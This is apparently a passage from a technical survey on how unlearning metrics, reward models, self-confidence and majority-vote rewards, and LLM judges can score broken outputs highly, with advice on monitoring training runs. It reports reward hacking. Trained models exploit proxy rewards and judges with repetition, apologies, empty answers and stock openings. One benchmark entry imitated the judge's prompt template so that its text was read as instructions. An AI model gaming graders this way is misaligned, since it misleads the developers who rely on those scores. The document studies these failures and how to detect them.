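The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse and adjusts the weights to make the correct answer less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why it tends to wreck the model. The method minimizes log P(a | q), which has no lower limit. Once the answer has almost no probability, there is nothing left to forget, but each further step can still change the model as much as before. Their alternative, usually shortened to NPO, minimizes

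(2/β) · log(1 + (P(a | q) / P₀(a | q))^β),

where P₀ is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. This quantity can't fall below zero, and the push on an answer fades as its probability approaches zero.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, examined single answers from a one-billion-parameter model after each kind of training. When they asked the model trained with gradient ascent about the professions of one author's parents, it kept repeating "always". When they asked the model trained with NPO what language another author writes in, it gave the right answer in different words.

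| Output | Probability | ROUGE-L | Inverted truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer to the language question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| "She mainly writes in English." | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| "always always always" and so on | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three scores are best for the useless text. They also improve greatly for the answer that still reveals the fact, because its wording shares only "writes in English" with the original sentence.

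ROUGE-L can also penalize good behavior. After forgetting a fact, a model may still keep the form of the answer and get the fact wrong, as a model that never learned the fact would. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shared wording can make this successful forgetting look like failure. A polite refusal can similarly score too high if it repeats the author's name. *REDaCT* (2026) reports this in a test of reasoning models that combines ROUGE-L with two measures of similar meaning. In about 1% of cases, the "correct" answer was itself a statement that no information was available, so a refusal matched it almost perfectly and counted as a failure to forget. An evaluator who picks the method with the lowest overlap may therefore prefer gibberish to a clear "I don't know".

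TOFU has a better measure, called forget quality. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of the unlearned model's truth ratios on all the forgotten questions with that of the reference model. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, which is the forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

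A model can fail this test by forgetting too much. Suppose the original model's truth ratios are around 0.4 and the reference model's are around 0.8. As gradient ascent makes the correct answers less probable, the ratios rise to 0.8 and then past it, perhaps to 5. The inverted truth ratio is then max(0, 1 − 5) = 0, a perfect score, but the model fails the test because its distribution of truth ratios is very different from the reference model's. Such overshooting would explain what Zhang and colleagues saw under gradient ascent, where forget quality improved briefly and then dropped quickly as the model collapsed into gibberish.

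A broken model can still score high on forget quality. Maini and colleagues found that, with the larger sets of authors to forget, the models with high forget quality had become unusable. The truth ratio depends only on the probabilities of answers that the evaluator supplies, so it can look normal even if the model's own text is a loop. The test is also weak when there are few questions, so a high p-value on a small set may just reflect the lack of data. With two authors to forget, each distribution has 40 values, and the gap must reach about 0.30 to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 values, a gap of about 0.10 is enough.

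A collapsed model can pass the tests for probability, ROUGE-L and the inverted truth ratio. It can also pass the test for forget quality, depending on when training stops.

### Failing to answer and never having known

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much unlearning research measures the wrong thing. A low ROUGE score shows that a model failed to produce the answer, but not that it behaves like a model never trained on the data. Such a model may make a sensible or partly correct guess, and so score well above zero. Refusing every question lowers the score further but makes the unlearned model less like that one.

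On the TOFU benchmark, Llama-2-7B had an average ROUGE score of 0.36 on questions about invented authors before it had seen any of them, and fine-tuning raised the score to 0.98. The initial score was well above zero because much of an answer's wording can be guessed from the question. A score near zero after unlearning is therefore suspicious, since a model that had never seen the material would score higher. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several older methods scored far below the retrained model on the forgotten questions, and interprets this as a sign that their answers were mostly nonsense.

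Evaluators can also compare the texts themselves. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) measured the probability that an unlearned model and a reference model each assigned to the other's answers. In its experiments, the model trained with NPO produced unrelated gibberish, despite the method's more stable training, and a model trained with another method refused every time. The reference model assigned low probability to both kinds of output. The unlearned models assigned much lower probability to the reference model's normal answers than a second reference model did.

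Rezaei and colleagues instead have a judge decide whether an answer most resembles the true answer, the reference model's answer or one of several false answers. One score counts how often the judge doesn't choose the true answer, and another counts how often it chooses the reference model's. If a judge faced with gibberish picked at random among seven choices, the first score would be a misleadingly good 86% and the second only 14%, so the second is the one to rely on.

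Whether a model should match the reference depends on the purpose. Someone with a legal right to have their data deleted can reasonably ask for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. But a model with no information about a person may invent facts about them, and many users would prefer a refusal. For dangerous knowledge, developers mainly want the model not to provide it. Gibberish serves none of these purposes. Yoon and colleagues don't object to goals other than matching the reference, but they want researchers to name them differently and test them by different standards.

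### Testing in pairs

An evaluator can expose a broken model by pairing each test for whether a behavior is gone with a test that requires a good answer. For safety, this means adding harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" In Bosco and Srinivasan's study, steering every prompt and steering only flagged prompts both lowered Falcon-Mamba's compliance with harmful requests from 98.0% to 5.0%. But the model steered on every prompt refused 86.0% of the harmless requests, while the model steered only on flagged prompts refused 12.0%, the same as the unsteered model.

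The harmless requests are useful only if the evaluator counts how many got a correct and readable answer. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a model that produces incoherent text also stops refusing. In one of the study's experiments, the strongest steering left no coherent replies, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 13.3% to 0%, which would look like a gain in helpfulness.

For unlearning, the second half of the pair is a set of facts that the model should keep. TOFU tests the model on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. It computes probability, ROUGE-L and the truth ratio for each group, scaled so that higher is better, and takes the harmonic mean of the nine numbers as "model utility". The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one number is close to zero. With eight values of 0.8 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 and the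 harmonic mean is 0.08.

Model utility can rise after unlearning, even though removing information can't teach a model anything. *TULIP* (2026) cites a Llama model whose score went from 0.627 to 0.690. Unlearning probably changes the probabilities in ways that raise the average while the written answers stay the same or get worse. *TULIP* therefore uses only ROUGE-L on answers the model writes itself.

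The choice of retained facts also matters. In one of Maini and colleagues' experiments, as the model forgot some invented authors, its performance dropped sharply on the remaining ones, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. An evaluator who tested only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

A test of general knowledge is still a useful check for total collapse. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, low accuracy counts as success, and a model that always picks the first of four options would score about 25%, the same as guessing. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) pairs WMDP with MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, on which the same model would also score about 25%. For a set of short biographies, the paper uses a more closely matched pair, measuring forgetting with questions about people's occupations and retention with questions about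 their university majors. When both questions are about the same person, a model that produces gibberish whenever it sees the name passes the forgetting test but fails the retention test.

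## Training against a reward model or the model's own confidence

Researchers tuning a steering method usually compare a few dozen settings. Reinforcement learning optimizes a score far more strongly, because every training step makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A flaw in the score that affects one output in fifty during testing can affect almost all of them by the end of training.

### From human preferences to a reward

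To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which one they prefer. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). Training adjusts these numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 7 means little by itself.

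Developers can use the reward model without further training, by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Alternatively, they can use reinforcement learning to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the price of drifting away from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare a generator with a scorer, measures the drift here. Developers add this penalty because a reward model learns from fairly ordinary responses and is less reliable on unusual ones. The best possible π is proportional to

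π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

### How a useful reward selects the worst output

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. Each response has an acceptability (the probability that it is a good response) and a score for a spurious feature that the reward model has learned to favor. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

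| Response | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The worst response has the highest reward. A developer who tested this reward on the starting model's outputs would probably be satisfied, because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. The formula for the best π then shows what happens as β falls:

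| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average acceptability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 | 3.90 |

Moderate optimization improves the model because it mostly replaces B with A. Once B is gone, C has a slightly higher reward than A. The average reward rises in every row, so a developer who plots only the reward can't see where the model starts to get worse.

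Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. With four samples, average acceptability rises to 0.84. With 100 samples, at least one is C in 87% of cases, and average acceptability drops to 0.47.

The KL penalty slows this down but doesn't specifically target bad text. If a model always gives the same response, its KL is −log of the response's probability under the starting model, which is only 3.9 nats for C. The penalty for loops is also small. The 20-token loop in the earlier perplexity example had a total surprise of 13.7 nats, compared with 46 nats for a sensible 20-token text in which each token has probability 0.1. A model that always writes the loop is therefore closer to the starting model than one that always writes the sensible text.

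### Gold and proxy reward models

The true acceptability of real responses is unknown, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) uses a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimize a language model against the proxy and score its outputs with both reward models. The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls.

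Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used the same design in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a proxy of 70 million. In one example, a model that had trained against a proxy for too long was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. It wrote repeatedly about ensuring "integrity and integrity" and "quality and quality". The response scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model.

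Scores from two reward models may not be on the same scale, so the gap of 8 points is hard to interpret. The trend over the whole run is better evidence. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score dropped steeply after a few thousand steps.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the proxy's uncertainty about each response and subtracted a penalty for it from the reward. This reduced over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, as did averaging several reward models. However, they cite earlier work in which a language model exploited all the reward models in a group at once, so agreement among similar reward models is weak evidence of quality.

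The gold-versus-proxy design shows clearly how over-optimization happens, but developers can't use it to predict when over-optimization will happen in a real training run. The gold model has flaws, and its labels are more consistent than human raters' labels.

More recent work studies what happens when the language model changes and the reward model doesn't. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model apologized more and more until the training run collapsed. Apologies are often appropriate, so this preference could easily look harmless in a set of ordinary responses.

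Their remedy is to update the reward model throughout training, using the language model's internal activations as extra input. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than people judged the responses, the original reward model picked the preferred response 72.3% of the time, and the updated versions 77.4% and 78.6%. But the updates use pairs that the reward model itself has ranked, without new human judgments. If the model ranks apologies first, the updates may well reinforce the error.

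Few over-optimized models end up repeating themselves. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, large models more often learn to look good to the evaluator, for example by giving longer or more flattering answers. Checking only for repetition would miss this.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an answer key or software tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where they have no answer key, some developers reward the language model for being confident, assuming that confident answers are more often right.

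*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares several such rewards. In the table, p is the probability of each token the model wrote, H is the entropy of its next-token distribution, U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and T is the number of tokens.

| Reward | Formula | What scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) Σ H | Text in which every next token is certain |
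| Average log probability | (1/T) Σ log p | Text in which every next token is certain |
| Probability of the response | The product of all p | Short text in which every next token is certain |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U‖next-token probabilities) | No upper limit; it grows as unlikely tokens become less likely |

Training with negative entropy as the reward is called entropy minimization. If two next tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06 nats. The reward therefore pushes the model to concentrate its probability on one continuation.

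Average log probability is the negative logarithm of output perplexity, with the model as its own scorer. Training on it therefore rewards the same outputs that make perplexity misleading as a measurement. The 20-token loop gets a reward of −0.68, compared with −2.3 for the sensible text with a probability of 0.1 per token. A response that repeats a single character can get very close to the maximum of 0 under both this reward and negative entropy, because the next character is almost certain.

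Multiplying the token probabilities instead favors short answers. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 scores higher than a 100-token explanation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

Even so, confidence rewards have produced real gains. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal et al., 2025) reports some, and other papers report gains from rewarding self-certainty. He et al. explain both the gains and the later failures by showing that all these methods sharpen preferences the model already has. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Sharpening pushes the right answer's share toward 100%, but would push it toward zero if the two percentages were reversed.

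In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method that based rewards only on the model's own outputs. The timing depended mainly on the starting model, and tuning the training setup couldn't prevent the fall. Self-certainty did even worse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), leading to collapse in all their settings.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

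In majority-vote training, the model writes several solutions to each problem and receives a reward for each one whose final answer matches the most common answer. The reward depends only on the final answers, so its average reaches the maximum of 1 when they all agree, whether or not they are right.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies this kind of voting without training and points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. Training can make the error permanent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under majority-vote rewards, the probability of a problem's initially most likely answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

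*From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked agreement among a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as it trained on competition mathematics. Agreement rose much faster when the model was rewarded for matching the majority vote among its answers than when it was rewarded for matching an answer key, but accuracy didn't rise along with agreement.

Models trained with majority-vote rewards can end up giving the same answer to every problem. Rahman and colleagues trained models this way on 1,024 problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer. In the majority-vote runs that failed, reward typically jumped suddenly, and then test performance dropped.

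The proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* predicts that the model will settle on a favorite answer for each problem, which would give many different answers across a set of problems. It therefore doesn't fully explain how a model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation.

In his simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−", and the software takes three samples. If the model answers "+" with probability p, the average push toward "+" is

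F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6 the push is 0.048 toward "+", and at p = 0.4 it is equally strong toward "−", so problems that didn't affect each other would settle on different answers. These problems do affect each other because they share the network's weights, and some weight changes make "+" more likely on every problem at once. Weights specific to one problem receive only that problem's share of the training signal, while shared weights receive the signal from all of them. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow.

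In his simulations, collapse set in once the number of problems exceeded roughly

N = 2.6 / (c² · log(F* / F)),

where c is how strongly the shared weights affect each problem, F is the push at the start and F* is its largest possible value, about 0.096. If the model starts with a 62% preference on each problem and c is 0.1 (an invented value), the limit is about 490 problems. If c is 0.2, it is about 120. If the starting preferences are above 79%, a shared bias shrinks and the model doesn't collapse.

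The theory fits a puzzling result that Ding quotes from He and colleagues. Training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently ended with rising reward and falling accuracy. A direct test in a small transformer also supported the theory, since removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory isn't yet practical for forecasting, because predictions based on the transformer's initial state were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

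### Why wrong votes can still train a model well

Majority-vote training can also work well. In the best-known example, TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and raised the accuracy of its majority vote among 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After training, the model's average accuracy on single answers was higher than the vote's accuracy before training, so the model hadn't just learned to give its old majority answers.

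Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) quote this result in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* and explain how it can happen. One training step combines the updates from many problems. In their measurements, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from other problems in the batch. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and it does lasting damage only if many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

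Suppose a batch has 256 problems with equally strong updates. If part of each update points in a common direction, such as toward more careful algebra, those parts add up to 256 times the length of one. Errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so their sum is only about 16 (√256) times the length of one.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues estimated the update that each of several rewards would produce on the same responses. They then calculated the cosine between each update and one based on the answer key. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

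| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key, rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, rewards flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Answer key, rewards flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key, rewards flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A general-purpose reward model | – | 0.982 |
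| Response length alone | – | −0.415 |

Flipping about 30% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the update. Flipping the same share by a common rule, for the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, turned the update away from the right direction. The reward model's value was close to 1 but measurably below it, because the model gives higher rewards to certain kinds of response on every problem. Giving higher rewards to apologies would be an error of this kind.

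In one training run, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66.

This is strong evidence that wrong votes can be harmless early in training, but it doesn't contradict the evidence of collapse. These runs lasted only about 20 steps, whereas the Qwen model collapsed on science questions after about 500. The directions of the errors were also slightly more similar from step to step than expected by chance, and this bias could grow in a longer run. Training with the answer key still produced the better model. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from answer-key training. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for answer-key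 training.

Several studies agree that the starting model largely determines whether these rewards work. He and colleagues say that the model's confidence has to match its correctness, although training on a small set stayed stable even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, majority voting helped only a Qwen model with extra mathematical training. It also worked for a Llama model after they trained it on worked solutions that included the reasoning, but training on the final solutions alone didn't help. Wilson and colleagues recommend using fresh, varied problems and votes from the current version of the model, so that errors are less likely to coincide.

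Changes to the voting scheme may delay a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found sharp declines under plain majority voting in all its settings and proposed a steadier variant. One version, as He and colleagues describe it, also rewards agreement with the majority answer to a rephrased question. But a model that gives the same answer to every question still earns the full reward.

### Monitoring a training run

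The training reward can't reveal any of these failures, so developers need measurements that aren't used in training. The most useful is an answer key for a few hundred problems that the model doesn't train on, or a reward model that someone else built from different preference data. A developer can then plot the training reward next to the held-out score and check whether the gap between them grows. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points when the model trained on the votes, but stayed between 9 and 10 when it trained on the answer key. With majority voting, a reward close to 1.0 is a warning sign unless the problems are very easy.

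Response length can be tracked without labels. Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed reward model using several standard methods. One method increased average response length by 47% and raised the model's win rate, as scored by a judge model, from 15.8% to 26.4%. After a correction for length, the win rate rose only from 15.5% to 21.4%, and the score on a second benchmark fell slightly. A sudden fall in length is also suspicious, especially if the reward is a product of token probabilities.

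Counting distinct answers both within and across problems helps detect collapse. As a model learns, its answers to the same problem should agree more often, but its answers to different problems should stay different. A model that gives only three distinct answers to 100 held-out problems with 70 different correct answers has collapsed. A normal count doesn't rule out other failures. When Ding added a bonus for varied answers across the batch, the small transformer no longer drifted to a single answer, but it collapsed in a different way and its accuracy still fell.

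Many developers also track the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy tends to fall even in a healthy run because training raises the probability of whatever has succeeded, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that lower entropy went with less varied responses and less reliable confidence. A rise in entropy can also be a bad sign. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, entropy rose sharply after step 15, and the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. An alarm on entropy should therefore have both an upper and a lower limit.

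Someone also has to read outputs from the same prompts at fixed steps. Reading the highest-scoring responses as well as random ones makes it much easier to spot exploitation early. In the three-response example, response C makes up about 5% of outputs at β = 0.05, when average acceptability is still near its peak. A reader has a one-in-three chance of missing C in 20 random outputs, but will almost certainly see it in the 20 highest-scoring outputs out of 200.

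Developers should set a stopping rule before the run, because they may be tempted to continue while the reward is rising. The rule might end training if held-out accuracy falls clearly below its best value at two checks in a row, or if more than 5% of outputs fail a repetition test. The accuracy threshold has to allow for sampling error. When accuracy is near 50%, the measured value can easily be off by 7 percentage points with 200 problems, or by 3 points with 1,000.

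Rahman and colleagues also suggest stopping when the training reward has levelled off and held-out performance stays flat. With eight training problems and an answer key, a Llama model's reward came within 1% of its maximum after 55 steps, and a math-specialized Qwen model's did so after 302. Neither improved much afterwards. Their definition of levelling off uses the highest reward of the whole run, which a developer doesn't know until the run is over, so a rule used during training has to look for a plateau over the last 50 steps or so.

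After stopping training, the developer can go back to the saved copy of the model with the best held-out score. The reported result should come from a second set of problems, as it should when choosing a steering strength.

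## Using a language model as judge

Most broken outputs are obvious to anyone who reads them, and a language model can read and score them. Several results in earlier sections already depend on such a judge. A judge can tell a good paragraph about carrots from the same few words about carrots repeated over and over, which perplexity and concept similarity can't do reliably. But some judges give the top score to an empty answer, and a judge can have this flaw even if it agrees closely with people on ordinary text.

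### What a judge sees

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the usual set-ups. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a request and one answer, and gives a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads a request and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either prompt can also include a reference answer. When GPT-4 compared answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases with the standard prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

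Single-answer grades can miss small differences and may shift with a different judge model. Pairwise comparison is more sensitive, but a win shows only that one answer was better than the other, and both may be useless. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had judges compare two similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and an early Claude model only 24%, so the researchers count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders.

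A judge's only information about the outputs it scores is what the evaluator puts in its prompt. As earlier sections explained, it needs several outputs to detect that they are alike, and the source text to detect invented facts in a summary. The prompt is one continuous text, so only formatting marks where the evaluator's instructions end and the tested model's answer begins.

### Early tests with worthless answers

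In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list at the top, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. All three correctly rated identical answers as a tie.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave each judge trivia questions along with the correct answers for reference. They submitted "Yes" as the reply to every question in one test and "Sure" in another. Some judges marked many of these replies as correct, notably a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters that agreed fairly well with people on real answers. Thakur and colleagues suspect that when a reply is unrelated to the question, the judge may grade one of the reference answers instead.

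Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a program that ignores the request and always returns the same text. A version of GPT-4 was the judge on three popular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Constant text | Best verified real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
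| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The winning text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt template, so the judge processed it as part of the instructions. Constant texts that consisted only of self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The benchmark's length correction, meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly, raised the winning text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

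### How newer judges treat empty answers

Those cheating texts took deliberate work, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that much simpler answers can pass. It tested ten, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock phrases that usually open a solution. Each judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the reply, and had to decide whether the reply matched the reference. The table shows the share of these worthless answers that each judge accepted across five sets of questions. It also shows each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

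| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Master-RM, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The large Qwen model would pass almost any check against human grades, but it accepted two-thirds of the worthless answers. For their own judge, Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to the 160,000 in its training set. Each added example contained only the first sentence of a solution and was labeled as wrong. Master-RM then rejected nearly all the worthless answers, including blanks and punctuation, without losing accuracy on real ones.

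By late 2026 some judges rarely accepted worthless answers, but newer models weren't reliably better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of the problems, and xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, on at most 0.4%. Qwen3.6-35B, also released in 2026, accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of the problems but almost never accepted the other kinds. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 kinds would be about 6%, which would hide its failure on the bracket. These are open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

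### When the judge supplies the training reward

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem during a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B provided the reward. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only opening phrases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same phrase.

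Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times on MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B's judgments as the only reward. In five of the runs, the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of 8,000 outputs, which they count as a collapse. Across these runs and ten more on school arithmetic, 88% of the wrongly approved outputs were empty. They then fine-tuned the judge on worthless answers labeled as wrong. In ten new MATH runs with this judge, the average number of wrong approvals fell from 655 to 42. None of these runs collapsed in this way, but two ended with very short outputs.

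A different judge, General-Verifier, led to collapse in all five runs that used it. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, this judge made up an answer and approved it.

A judge can have several flaws, and a model in training doesn't necessarily exploit the one that the judge accepts most often. Lyu and colleagues predict which comes first from what they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · a,

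where N is the number of outputs per training step, p is the share of outputs that show a particular worthless pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. In one run with 256 outputs per step, the model wrote one pattern 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern on 90% of problems, but the model wrote it only 0.6% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The model exploited the more frequent pattern first.

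In all 12 main runs where the model exploited its judge, the pattern with the highest exposure came first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The model did not exploit any judge on easy problems, where honest solutions earned rewards more often.

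Lyu and colleagues first trained the model to write the worthless patterns occasionally. Without that training, it produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs that skipped it showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But strong steering can make such patterns more frequent without any such training. If 40% of a steered model's outputs are a lone bracket, a judge that accepts brackets 84.7% of the time will wrongly approve about 34% of all outputs.

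Judges can also harm training by rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to name 98% of such capitals in new questions. It could still produce the answers, since it got 94% right when "I don't know" was blocked as a reply. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal this problem.

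Gupta and Joshi conclude that the number of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning, which is consistent with the earlier experiment with randomly flipped rewards. Wrong approvals that the model can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause a collapse. Their evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

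### Obeying the answer, rewarding its form, or grading the wrong thing

Judges approve bad text for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not fix another. A constant text won AlpacaEval because the judge treated words inside the answer as instructions. Steering is unlikely to produce such text by accident, but training against a judge might. On 90% of problems, one small mathematics judge in Lyu and colleagues' study accepted a bare assurance that the answer was correct. Better grading criteria may not help, because the answer can override them. For questions with a definite answer, software can extract the final result and pass only that to the judge. Counting exact duplicates would also have exposed the AlpacaEval entry, which gave the same reply to all 805 requests.

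Padded lists and stock openings raise a judge's score because they make an answer look good. Asking the judge to reason before deciding doesn't reliably fix this. When Zhao and colleagues combined such reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts, the share of worthless answers accepted fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the large Qwen2.5 judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

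Thakur and colleagues suggest that the judge grades the reference answer, which may better explain why it accepts empty answers, since these have no form to reward. Another result from Zhao and colleagues fits this idea. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the reply with the reference, the large Qwen judge's acceptance of worthless answers fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

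The rest of the prompt matters as well. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question, and their Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted one stock opening on 86% of problems. When Zhao and colleagues included the question in a test on MATH, the same model accepted the same opening 24% of the time. The two tests also used different problems, but evaluators still have to test the exact judge and prompt they plan to use.

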